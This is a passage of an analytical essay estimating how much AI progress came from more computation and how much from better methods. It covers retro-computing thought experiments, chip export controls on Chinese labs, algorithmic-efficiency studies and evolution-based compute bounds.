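Using that speed would have been difficult. ASCI Red had 1,212 gigabytes of memory, 200 times as much as the two cards, but it was divided among 7,264 nodes with about 170 megabytes each. AlexNet's parameters take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each, so no node could have held the whole network. Training also corrected the parameters after every batch of 128 pictures, about 840,000 times in all. To finish in five days, thousands of nodes would have had to complete each batch and exchange their results in half a second. OpenAI notes that even between 2014 and 2016, researchers gained less and less from dividing a training run among more chips. A tenth of full speed may therefore be optimistic for 1997.

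The training images were also missing. Before ImageNet, nobody had collected and labelled the 1.2 million images that AlexNet trained on, though at the size it used they would have filled only 2% of ASCI Red's disks.

Some of the missing methods mattered more than others. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the network memorised too much without dropout, although dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. If the older curve had made ASCI Red's training six times slower, as it did in the test on a small network, eight weeks would have become almost a year. AlexNet could have managed without some of its other refinements. Balancing the outputs of neighbouring neurons lowered the error by only 1.2 percentage points, and changing how the network summarised small patches lowered it by 0.3. A version with half as many feature detectors in most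 layers, trained on a single graphics card, was only 1.2 points worse. AlexNet won its contest by almost 11 points, so it would probably have won with half the hardware.

By 2019, programmers could match AlexNet with 1/44 of the computation, according to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*. ASCI Red could have done that much computation in little more than a day at a tenth of its speed. But they had found their methods using far faster machines. A researcher with only the methods of 1997 would have needed eight weeks for each attempt, which allows about six attempts a year. A well-funded national project might have produced something like AlexNet soon after 2000 if it had also paid for the training pictures, but an ordinary laboratory could not have.

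### A language model on a 1998 computer

Running a modern neural network on an old computer is much easier than training it there. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes a test on a Pentium II, a common processor of the late 1990s. The machine had 128 megabytes of memory, according to Hackaday's *Modern AI On Vintage Hardware* (2025). The models used the design of Llama 2, Meta's language model. One with 260,000 parameters produced 39 tokens a second, and one with 15 million parameters produced about one token a second. EXO Labs estimated from a short trial that a model with a billion parameters would produce 0.0093 tokens a second. At that rate, a paragraph of 100 tokens would take about three hours.

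The 15-million-parameter model can write simple children's stories. If each token takes two operations per parameter, the processor ran at about 30 million FLOP/s. Training the model on 20 tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, would require 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That would take the same computer 28 years, while ASCI Red could do it in three days at a tenth of its speed. So the design of a language model would have been useful in the 1990s, but only someone with a supercomputer could have found that out. The training text would have been another obstacle, because the model learned from stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written.

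### What graphics chips changed

Between 2009 and 2011, several groups moved existing kinds of neural network onto graphics chips and found out how much slow processors had limited them. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng worked with networks that learn from unlabelled examples, one layer at a time. They listed four recent networks of this type, with between 1.6 million and 3.8 million parameters, and wanted to train one with 100 million. That took several weeks on an ordinary processor and about a day on a graphics card.

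The graphics card was 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core processor, with the largest gains for large networks. When Karpathy ran the 1989 digit reader on a modern graphics chip, it trained more slowly than on his laptop, probably because the network was too small to keep the chip busy. Researchers with small networks therefore had little reason to switch to graphics chips, and those without graphics chips had little reason to try large networks. This fits Gwern's account of why the field moved so late. Raina and colleagues expected larger networks to perform better, but they measured only speed.

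In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group trained plain neural networks, the best of which misread a record low of 0.35% of the MNIST digits. That network had 12 million weights and took 114.5 hours to train on a graphics card. An ordinary processor, 40 times slower, would have taken six months. They estimated that processors from more than a decade earlier were at least 20 times slower still, so the same training would then have taken at least ten years.

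Cireşan and colleagues suggested from this that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in methods. However, a convolutional network in their own comparisons had misread only 0.40% of the same digits in 2003, before researchers could easily program graphics chips for general use. The extra computation let a much simpler design do about as well as the convolutional network, with only five fewer mistakes on 10,000 test digits.

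The group's next paper provides stronger evidence that hardware mattered. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, trained convolutional networks on graphics cards in days instead of months and used the time they saved to repeat their experiments. They trained 250 networks in four versions to recognise objects in NORB, a collection of stereo photographs of small toys. The best version had an average error of 2.53%, compared with a previous record of 2.87%. But individual networks of that version, which differed only in their random starting weights, had errors from 1.72% to 3.69%. A researcher with time for only one run might have seen a large improvement on the record or a clear failure. Results on NORB varied unusually widely, as Cireşan and colleagues pointed out, but slow computers made it hard on any task to tell whether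 a good result came from luck or a better method.

In 2011, a year before AlexNet, a group of such networks won a contest in recognising traffic signs without using ImageNet. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) gives their error rate as 0.56%, about half the human rate of 1.19% and a sixth of the rate of the best method that didn't use neural networks. The survey calls these networks on graphics chips "not a breakthrough in the scientific sense". They combined known methods with faster hardware. Recognising traffic signs is a much narrower task than sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, so the result shows only that faster chips were enough for some tasks without a huge collection of pictures.

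*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) reported that Google's network for recognising cats took three days to train on 1,000 machines without graphics chips. Training AlexNet would have taken one ordinary processor about three years. A thousand of them could have done it in about a day if the work had divided perfectly, and in a week or two if it had not. Search companies already ran thousands of machines in the early 2000s, although each was slower. They could have trained something like AlexNet several years earlier if anyone there had thought it worth using the machines and labelling the data.

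### How much computation an invention takes

Training one network shows how much computing power a known method needs, but inventing the method also takes experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure the computing power used in such experiments. He listed 36 innovations behind the pretraining of two open language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough detail, he worked out the total training compute of its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

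About half of the innovations Barnett examined used no more computation than the training of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. About half also used no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concluded that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow the invention of better methods dramatically.

Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and the inventor only had to check that they ran faster. Several of the nine divide a large model among many chips. Their inventors used hardware equivalent to between about five and several hundred H100s, but a laboratory limited to eight chips would have had less use for most of these methods.

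The limits also look looser than they are because many of the innovations are old. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. Eight of the 36 innovations date from 2024, and according to Barnett's table, each took more computation than GPT-2. If the trend continues, he expects the typical innovation of 2028 to take 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, so a limit that once allowed half of the innovations could soon allow hardly any.

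Eight H100s are also far more than anyone had when neural networks were out of favour. The fastest computer of 2000 was ASCI White (TOP500, *No. 1 system from November 2000 to November 2001*). Netlib, an archive of scientific software and data, lists its theoretical peak as 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. In the same high-precision arithmetic, eight H100s reach up to 5.35 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 44 times as much, according to NVIDIA (2024). Neural networks can use less precise arithmetic, in which eight H100s reach about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s according to Barnett, or 650 times ASCI White's peak.

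The next table applies this to five of Barnett's innovations. It assumes that ASCI White ran at the 4.9 × 10¹² FLOP/s it achieved in its first test and that each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

| Innovation | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on ASCI White | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits words into tokens (2015) | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 3 weeks | 47 minutes |
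| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3 months | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run Transformers (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 4 years | 2 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | 1.05 × 10²³ | 680 years | 1 year |
| Predicting several tokens at once (2024) | 3.85 × 10²³ | 2,500 years | 4 years |

In 2000, running the original Transformer experiments would have taken three months on the fastest computer in the world. Experiments for the recent innovations would not have been feasible. With enough time, a researcher could run even the Chinchilla experiments on eight H100s, so limiting hardware but not time allows more research than Barnett's count suggests.

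Barnett's figures could be too low or too high. They could be too low because he counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests of whether a method still helps in much larger models. His figure for the Transformer includes every model in the paper and is about five times OpenAI's earlier figure, but it still omits whatever the inventors tried and dropped. The figures could be too high because people with plenty of computing power use it freely. With less, they would have run smaller experiments and stopped the bad ones sooner. Barnett also left out reinforcement learning and everything else that happens after pretraining.

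Some useful inventions took very little computing power. OpenAI's list of results from modest amounts of computation includes Adam, the weight-correction rule on which AdamW is based. Adam took less than 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which ASCI Red could have done in 16 hours. The variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and generate new ones, took less than 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which even the Windows 98 computer could have done in about six months. Computers in the 1990s were powerful enough to test both ideas, although few people then had networks large enough to make them valuable.

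### Chinese laboratories under chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. This limits the computing power of capable laboratories that know the current methods, so it is a kind of natural experiment, though companies have partly got around the restrictions. Many Chinese companies turned to renting chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. In mid-2025, Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that banned chips worth $1 billion had entered the country since April.

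DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known case of better methods replacing a great deal of computation. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per token for each parameter in use, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta used more than ten times as much to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which was about as capable and came out five months earlier.

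But DeepSeek had enough computing power for large experiments. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia designed to comply with the first US export rules. That is 256 times as many chips as Barnett's limit allows. Five of the 17 innovations he lists for the model came from DeepSeek itself, and four of those took more than 8 × 10²² FLOP to develop. He warns that companies tend to cite their own work, so DeepSeek's share may be too high.

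Running the models was harder than training them. Mint reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 beat some leading American models on coding and science tests in July 2025, but ran so slowly that the company publicly acknowledged users' complaints within days of the launch. A model is trained once, but every new user adds to the computation needed to run it.

Chinese laboratories may also have saved computation by copying. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one, and so benefits from the computation that went into the other model. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation of its Claude models, and attributed them to Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, among others. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation and credits changes in the model's design. To the extent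 that copying helped, good Chinese models don't show that a laboratory could have reached the same level with the same chips without a more capable model to copy.

Both routes became harder in late 2026. Since November 19, a US rule has required licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a cluster of that size could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. The same cluster would need more than 300 years for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the largest of 2026.

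The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, quotes an unnamed person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations. The person said the company has released a major model about every six months and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Chips available in China could not make up the difference, the person said. If training speed alone set the pace of releases, a doubled interval would mean that Moonshot expected to lose about half its computing power. This is a second-hand account of an internal forecast, and Moonshot may not lose all its overseas computing, because the US government will consider licence requests case by case.

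The same report shows how easily the two causes get mixed up. Z.AI had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. The chip rule was only days old, so it can hardly explain most of that delay, though it could push the release into 2027. One source blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation. But distillation is still possible. Moonshot has reportedly started distilling models from Google and Meta since Anthropic and OpenAI made copying more difficult.

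Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that blocking distillation mostly affects post-training, the refinement of a model after pretraining, and so slows the smaller updates between major releases. Losing remote chips, he said, affects the large pretraining runs behind the major releases. If Chan is right, a shortage of chips should delay new flagship models but leave the smaller updates on schedule.

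The overall lag is a poor measure of either effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September 2026 estimate that openly available models, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind the best, and reports that the gap for Chinese models may grow to nine months. Either gap is much shorter than the 23 years between LeCun's digit reader and AlexNet. But Chinese laboratories can read how others built their models, and sometimes train on those models' outputs, while researchers in 1989 had no working example to follow.

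Comparing the Chinese companies should be more informative. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other developers do, who also use Chinese hardware. DeepSeek and Z.AI have been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend chips. The American companies' defences against copying apply to all of them, so if Moonshot's and Alibaba's major releases slow down in 2027 while DeepSeek's and Z.AI's keep their pace, the chip rule will be the likelier cause.

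## How much progress came from computation and how much from better methods

To compare better methods with more hardware, researchers convert the methods into the computation they save. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance:

compute-equivalent gain = FLOP needed with the old method ÷ FLOP needed with the new one

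A method with a gain of 3 is worth as much as three times the hardware, at least for reaching that level of performance.

### Matching AlexNet for less

Hernandez and Brown compared image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 by the computation each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. The most efficient was EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design from Google. It needed about 4 passes through the training pictures instead of 90, or 22 times fewer, and each pass took half as much arithmetic:

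22 × 2 = 44

Better methods cut the computation needed to train a network of AlexNet's quality from 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to about 10¹⁶ in seven years. At the pace of Moore's law, chips improved about 11-fold over the same period, so methods did more than chips to lower the cost of training such a network.

The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. The gain also depends on the target accuracy. An old network needs only a little extra computation to reach an easy target, which makes newer methods seem to add little, but it may never reach a hard target with any amount of computation. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the choice of target can change the estimated pace of progress about tenfold.

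Hernandez and Brown think their method understates progress, because it measures improvement only after someone has first achieved a result. They suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, until it matched DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken a thousand times as much computation as AlphaGo did. The 44-fold figure likewise leaves out the inventions that made AlexNet possible, which matter most for explaining the long wait before 2012.

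### Sharing the credit for language models

Language models provide many more data points. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with their size, their training data and their loss on standard texts. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss and let parameters and data become more effective every year:

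L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the time in years. The fitted values of a and b measure how quickly methods improved. According to the fit, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, although any figure from 5 to 14 months is plausible.

Between 2014 and 2023, better methods produced a gain of about 22,000-fold, while training compute grew about a million-fold. Because the two gains multiply, the simplest way to compare their contributions is to count doublings. A factor of 22,000 is 14.4 doublings and a factor of a million is 19.9, so methods account for 42% of the doublings.

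*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites the same 22,000-fold gain from methods for 2012 to 2023, alongside growth in computation of about 10⁷-fold, or 23.3 doublings. These figures lower methods' share of the total doublings to 38%. The difference seems to come from the dates. At the measured pace, methods produce a 22,000-fold gain in less than ten years, and over the full eleven years they would produce a gain of about 90,000-fold. If the gain from methods doubles every 8 months and computation doubles every 6, methods supply 6/14 of the doublings, or 43%, over any period.

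Another way to share the credit, besides counting doublings, is to calculate how much of the gain would be lost without each cause. Together, more computation and better methods increased effective computation 22-billion-fold. Without the better methods, the increase would have been only a million-fold, and without the extra computation, only 22,000-fold. Both are less than 0.01% of the total, so by this measure each cause was responsible for more than 99.99% of the gain.

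Ho and colleagues also used the Shapley value, a technique from game theory. They added the causes of improvement one at a time in every possible order and averaged how much each one lowered the predicted error. By this measure, better methods account for 5% to 40% of the improvement. They account for about 19% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, but only about 7% from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3, because spending on computation was growing faster by then.

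The shares change again if "computation" means only the general improvement in chips. Moore's law accounts for about 4.5 doublings in nine years, or 13% of the total progress. The other 15 doublings of training compute came from larger budgets, longer runs and chips designed for this kind of arithmetic. By this count, better methods contributed about as much as these three sources combined, and about three times as much as Moore's law.

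The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues found no two models in their collection that differed in efficiency by even a factor of 10,000. Their fit also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text, since either reduces the data a model needs.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss.

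| Newer component | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|
| Normalising the input of each block instead of its output | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of the plain rule for correcting weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark the order of words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Less than 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the network for sequences that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed in 1997 and the usual choice for text before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching designs, predicts a 21.7-fold advantage for the modern Transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T did because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts, so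 the test would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so the researchers used estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Including these raises the total to about 76-fold, which still leaves a 290-fold gap between what experiments on small networks can explain and the 22,000-fold gain in the historical record.

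To see whether the gains grow with scale, they trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a curve to each. C is the training compute, and the formulas give the part of the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9:

Transformer: 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: 39.7 / C^0.067

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as computation increases, so its advantage keeps growing. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation makes the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain about 1.9 times larger. The last two rows below are extrapolations. The final row is for a Transformer that uses older components and divides computation between model size and data as Kaplan and colleagues did.

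| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Loss of 3.4 above the floor | 7.9 |
| Loss of 2.5 above the floor | 29 |
| Computation typical of 2017 | 77 |
| Computation typical of 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | 352 |

Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between size and data, the "Chinchilla rebalancing", also depends on scale. It makes little difference to some small models but is worth a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 level. Everything else together is worth 2.6:

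352 × 3.7 × 2.6 = about 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers and the rebalancing account for 88% of this reconstructed gain, with the Transformer alone accounting for 72%. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, improved tokens, many untested innovations or errors in their extrapolation could explain the rest.

If they are right, many of the new methods would have helped little on small machines. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have gained only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years. A 500-MIPS computer of 1998 would have needed about eight months to perform even 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two fitted curves cross near 10¹³ FLOP, which suggests that an LSTM would do better below that point. A 1-MIPS computer of 1990 would have needed four months to perform 10¹³ FLOP.

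The crossing point is well below the range of the fit, so it is only a rough estimate. But it is consistent with Karpathy's finding that a tiny Transformer did worse than LeCun's 1989 design. Someone who had thought of the Transformer in 1990 would probably have tested it, seen no benefit and dropped it. Some of the missing methods therefore also depended on computing power, because nobody could have seen their benefits without it.

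The yearly rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose developers keep using the same mixture-of-experts Transformer and only make it larger each year. Their methods appear to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not compared with an ordinary Transformer, where the gain stays twofold. Some of the steady progress that Ho and colleagues measured may therefore have come from the Transformer, invented in 2017, gaining a larger advantage as models grew.

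*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research group Forethought, uses an earlier version of these results to estimate how much methods would have improved if training runs had stopped growing. Between 2017 and 2025, as training compute grew, better methods made training 21,400 times more efficient. If compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, almost all of it from the Transformer.

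The main weakness is how far the results are extrapolated. The networks had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs stopped short of 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the conclusions are about training runs roughly 100,000 times larger. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves anchored at 10¹⁶ FLOP. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure.

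The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and few have done the same for LSTMs. Better settings might have narrowed the gap. But Gundlach and colleagues may have underrated other innovations. They assumed that mixture-of-experts models gain a factor of 2 at every scale, while Forethought cites one estimate of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, with the gain growing with computation in both.

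The claim that Transformers benefit more from scale than LSTMs is fairly well supported, since a 2021 study of speech models found the same pattern. It is still uncertain how much more they benefit at the scale of today's models. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, so a larger test would not be hard to pay for.

### Bias and newer estimates

Ho and colleagues' estimate has another problem, which more models of the same kind would not solve. Companies choose how much to spend on training after seeing how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this can bias the estimate in either direction. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the estimate understates progress in methods because part of those companies' success is wrongly attributed to data. If companies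 with good methods use less data because they are already ahead, the estimate overstates progress. In a simulation with a true rate of progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

Whitfill suspects the published figure is too high. In experiments that keep the method fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04, so it greatly underestimates the benefit of extra data and attributes the resulting improvement to the passage of time. Dividing one exponent by the other suggests that the pace of progress is overstated by a factor of about nine. If that held for the whole rate, better methods would have halved the necessary computation every six years instead of every eight months, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold.

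A threefold gain is hard to believe. Hernandez and Brown compared the computation that particular networks needed to reach the same performance, and found a 44-fold gain for images and a 61-fold gain for translation, the latter in only three years. Whitfill himself calls the factor of nine a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their collection. Still, the correction shows that the 8-month figure could be far off.

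All these estimates leave out most of the gains made after pretraining, which have been large in recent models. Later studies include some of these gains by using test scores instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, drew a line through the models that had reached each level of ability with the least computation so far.

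| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Yearly gain from methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on text, reconstructed from experiments | 2.1 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on text | 3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6 |
| MIRI | Test scores, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10 (range 2 to 50) |

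The best guess in the last row comes from Anson Ho, who now considers the figures in both studies that bear his name very uncertain. If methods improve 10-fold a year and training compute grows 5-fold, methods account for 59% of the combined growth, measured in doublings. The share is 30% at the low end of Ho's range and 71% at the high end.

Ho doubts that algorithms alone could improve tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks better data explains much of the difference, along with methods that gain from scale. Some of the measured gain may also come from the way people count computation. DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of its training compute. Leaving out the computation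 that went into BERT makes this look like a more than thirtyfold improvement in methods.

Running a trained model has become cheaper too. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and better methods accounted for a fall of about 3-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combined that result with three estimates for training and got an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year from better methods.

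Methods seem to matter less for the most capable models than for cheap ones. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They found that improvements shared across the industry produced a 7.5-fold gain, while the training compute of the top-scoring models grew almost 5,000-fold. They attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to computation.

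Mertens and colleagues' figure of 5,000-fold growth in training computation depends heavily on GPT-4.5. They put its training at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, based on an outside guess. Epoch AI's estimate for the same model is about 60 times lower, which would reduce the growth to about 80-fold. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such guesses, they still found that computation mattered most at the frontier, but they had to drop the largest proprietary models. They also excluded models trained to reason at length, which accounted for much of the later progress.

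Below the frontier, the computation that major developers needed for a modest score on the same test fell 50-fold. So MIRI's high figure and the modest share that Mertens and colleagues found at the frontier can both be roughly right. MIRI measured how quickly developers learn to match an existing ability with less computation, but reaching a new level first may still take a much larger training run.

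### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Computation and methods improved over the same years, and each helped the other. The experiments that lead to new methods need computation, and Barnett's catalogue suggests that the amount they need is rising quickly. Good methods also attract money. AlexNet's success gave companies a reason to buy graphics chips for neural networks, and scaling laws gave them a reason to pay for much larger training runs. Because computation and methods improved together, statistical fits that assign different shares of the progress to each can match the record almost equally well.

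Some good methods also go unnoticed, and some mistakes uncorrected, until training runs reach a certain size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake in Kaplan and colleagues' recipe lasted until 2022 partly because it did little harm while models were small. Forethought argues that larger runs make good methods easier to find. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have beaten an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and people would have noticed. Other methods, by contrast, look good only in small tests.

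Some methods are also hard to credit because they save no computation but make more of it usable. They may keep a network stable through longer training, for example, or allow the work to be divided among more chips. Measures of compute-equivalent gain miss such improvements, so the gains from the larger training runs they allow appear to come from computation alone.

The best way around these problems is to run both old and new programs on both old and new computers. Johannes Fichte and two colleagues did this in 2020 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems, according to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. New programs on computers from about 1999 solved about as many puzzles as old programs on new computers, so twenty years of better programs had helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

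Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han applied the idea to language models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained a model on each of the 49 combinations. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold, but the newest recipe with the newest text gained only about 15-fold over the oldest pair. The gains overlapped when combined, as in Gundlach and colleagues' tests.

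Patel and Han chose the combinations themselves, so Whitfill's objection doesn't apply. Their result may not hold for large models, though. Patel and Han used about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's training compute for their runs and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Several of the recipe changes were also meant to keep large runs stable, so they help little in small ones.

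A convincing version would repeat the grid at several scales and tune the old methods as carefully as the new ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists efficiency estimates at multiple scales among the data economists most need to separate the effects of methods from those of computation. Running all 49 combinations at 10²³ FLOP would take about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $7 million plus the cost of tuning, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

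Even that experiment would show only how much existing methods help at each scale, not whether people would have invented them with less computing power. To find out, a funder could randomly assign large or small computing budgets to similar research groups and compare what they discover. Whitfill instead suggests looking for an outside event that changes how much computation companies use without affecting their methods. The American chip rules don't quite meet that condition, because a laboratory short of chips can run fewer experiments and has a stronger reason to look for methods that save computation.

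## How much computation it would take to repeat evolution

Evolution produced the human brain through random variation and selection, without an inventor. A computer that repeated this process on a large enough scale should produce something comparable. The computation required would be an upper limit on the amount needed to create intelligence, since engineers who understand anything about the problem should need less.

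Moravec relied on a version of this argument in his 1998 exchange with Hanson. He assumed that engineers could reach AI through a feasible amount of trial and error. His reasons were that evolution had needed at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including the failures, and that engineering had already repeated much of evolution's progress. He estimated that information technology was repeating the evolution of nervous systems about 10 million times as fast as it first happened.

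Moravec didn't explain the 10¹⁸. It would fit a single line of ancestors with a billion animals alive at any time and a new generation every year for a billion years. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate of 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ for all the creatures that have ever lived. Neither count can be converted directly into computing power, because testing a worm takes far less computation than testing an ape.

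Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments from evolution. The first is that if a blind process could create intelligence, engineers may soon be able to do it by some method of their own. This is plausible, but it doesn't tell us how much computation they would need, and it depends on how clever they are. The second is that a computer fast enough to match the work of natural selection could produce intelligence by running an evolutionary program, which creates many varied candidates, keeps the best and varies them again. This requires no insight into how intelligence works, and anyone can try to estimate how much computation it would take.

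### Counting the neurons

In an evolutionary program, testing the candidates usually takes more computation than creating them. To test a brain, the computer has to simulate how it develops, learns and behaves. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted the neurons in the world's animals, starting with insects:

10¹⁹ insects × 10⁵ neurons each, as in a fruit fly = 10²⁴ neurons

10²⁴ neurons × 10, to allow for all other animals = 10²⁵ neurons

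10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹, to fit a billion years into one = 10³⁴ neurons' worth of simulation

10³⁴ × 1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s

A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations take about 1.2 million. Dividing the neuron into many compartments multiplies the computation by another 1,000 to 10,000. Models that treat groups of neurons as units need 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the simple model. Simulating humans adds little to the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

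Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating evolution in a year would take a computer running at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, but their own inputs imply a low end of 10³⁴. Over a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, the corrected range comes to between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Their printed low end would give 3 × 10³⁸. The fastest computer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, it would take about a century to reach even the printed low end.

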